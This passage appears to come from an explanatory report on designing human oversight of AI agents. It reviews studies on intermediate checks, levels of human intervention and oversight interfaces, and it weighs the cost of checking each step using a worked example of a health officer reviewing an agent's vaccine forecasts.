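Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people, who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Compared with a single check at the end, intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. This is good evidence that well-timed pauses can save time overall. But the model assumes that people notice errors when they look, and an officer who saw only a case count would miss the duplicated batch however many pauses there were.

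### Levels of intervention

Once the officer has found an error, she needs a way to correct it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes six levels of intervention, ordered by mental effort, mainly the amount of planning each requires. The examples here apply Herrmann's levels for case-by-case decisions to the officer.

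| Level | Intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject the decision until new information arrives or a deadline passes | Wait for next week's counts |
| 2 | Reject or change the decision in this case | Change "buy" to "do not buy" |
| 3 | Change data, thresholds or rules for this case | Delete the duplicate batch and rerun |
| 4 | Change parameters or rules to explore the effect | See which batches move the forecast across 0.2 |
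| 5 | Change parameters or rules for certain future cases | Exclude the laboratory until it repairs its upload |
| 6 | Change several connected decisions, allowing for side effects | Move vaccine between districts that share a budget |

Herrmann's interventions are temporary, unlike an emergency stop or a permanent reconfiguration. He gives the example of truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking system because it reacts to cars joining the motorway, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the system briefly would avoid this. If drivers pressed it at every junction, that would be a reason to change the system itself.

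He derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions and did not test them. He notes that no complete interface of this kind exists yet, which makes testing difficult. The order is also questionable in the officer's case, because deleting a duplicate batch at level 3 may take less thought than replacing the agent's decision with her own at level 2. Deleting the batch also corrects the analysis, the forecast and the explanation, whereas changing "buy" to "do not buy" leaves the wrong case count in the report. But she can work at level 3 only if the agent keeps its intermediate results and can restart from one of them. Building that takes more work than adding a "reject" button, and the department also has to decide who may change what and record each change.

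### What overseers asked for

People may also need help to stop redoing the agent's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 people who had experience marking student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

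The participants then designed interfaces on paper. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for example to find borderline fails or marks the system was uncertain about. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, because these encouraged people to mark everything again. One group separated finding errors from correcting them.

These choices have drawbacks. Without an accept button, any mark that nobody examines stands by default, so the overseer moves from approving each mark ("in the loop") to monitoring and stepping in when needed ("on the loop"). Looking for borderline fails protects students from unfairly low marks but does little about unfairly high ones. Some people also chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which might keep them interested but miss the worst errors. Faas and colleagues drew 12 design considerations from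 the results and described the trade-offs between them, but nobody has tested whether the paper designs help people catch more errors.

### The case against checking every step

People use agents largely for their speed, and checking every step can remove that advantage. One participant in Zhou and colleagues' study said that if she had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". If the officer spends half an hour checking each of the four steps, a 20-minute report takes more than two hours. For 200 districts, the checks would take 400 hours, and the officer would probably start approving steps without reading them, leaving the department with slower reports and no more protection than before.

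This is a strong objection to checking everything, but the value of a check depends on how much an error would cost. In the four-step example, checks raise the share of sound reports from 81% to 92%. If a wrong report costs the department 250,000 on average, the checks are worth about 27,000 per report, far more than two hours of the officer's time. If it costs only 500, they are worth about 54, so she should let the agent work alone and have someone audit a sample.

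She can also divide the checking between herself and software. Automatic comparisons of the later steps gave 89% in the example. If she checks only the collected reports against what she knows of the clinics and catches 60% of the errors there, the figure returns to 92%, and she spends half an hour instead of two hours. If one search supplies the data for all 200 districts, she needs to check it only once. These figures depend on invented error rates, so the department would first have to measure how often its agent goes wrong at each step and how many of those errors the software catches.
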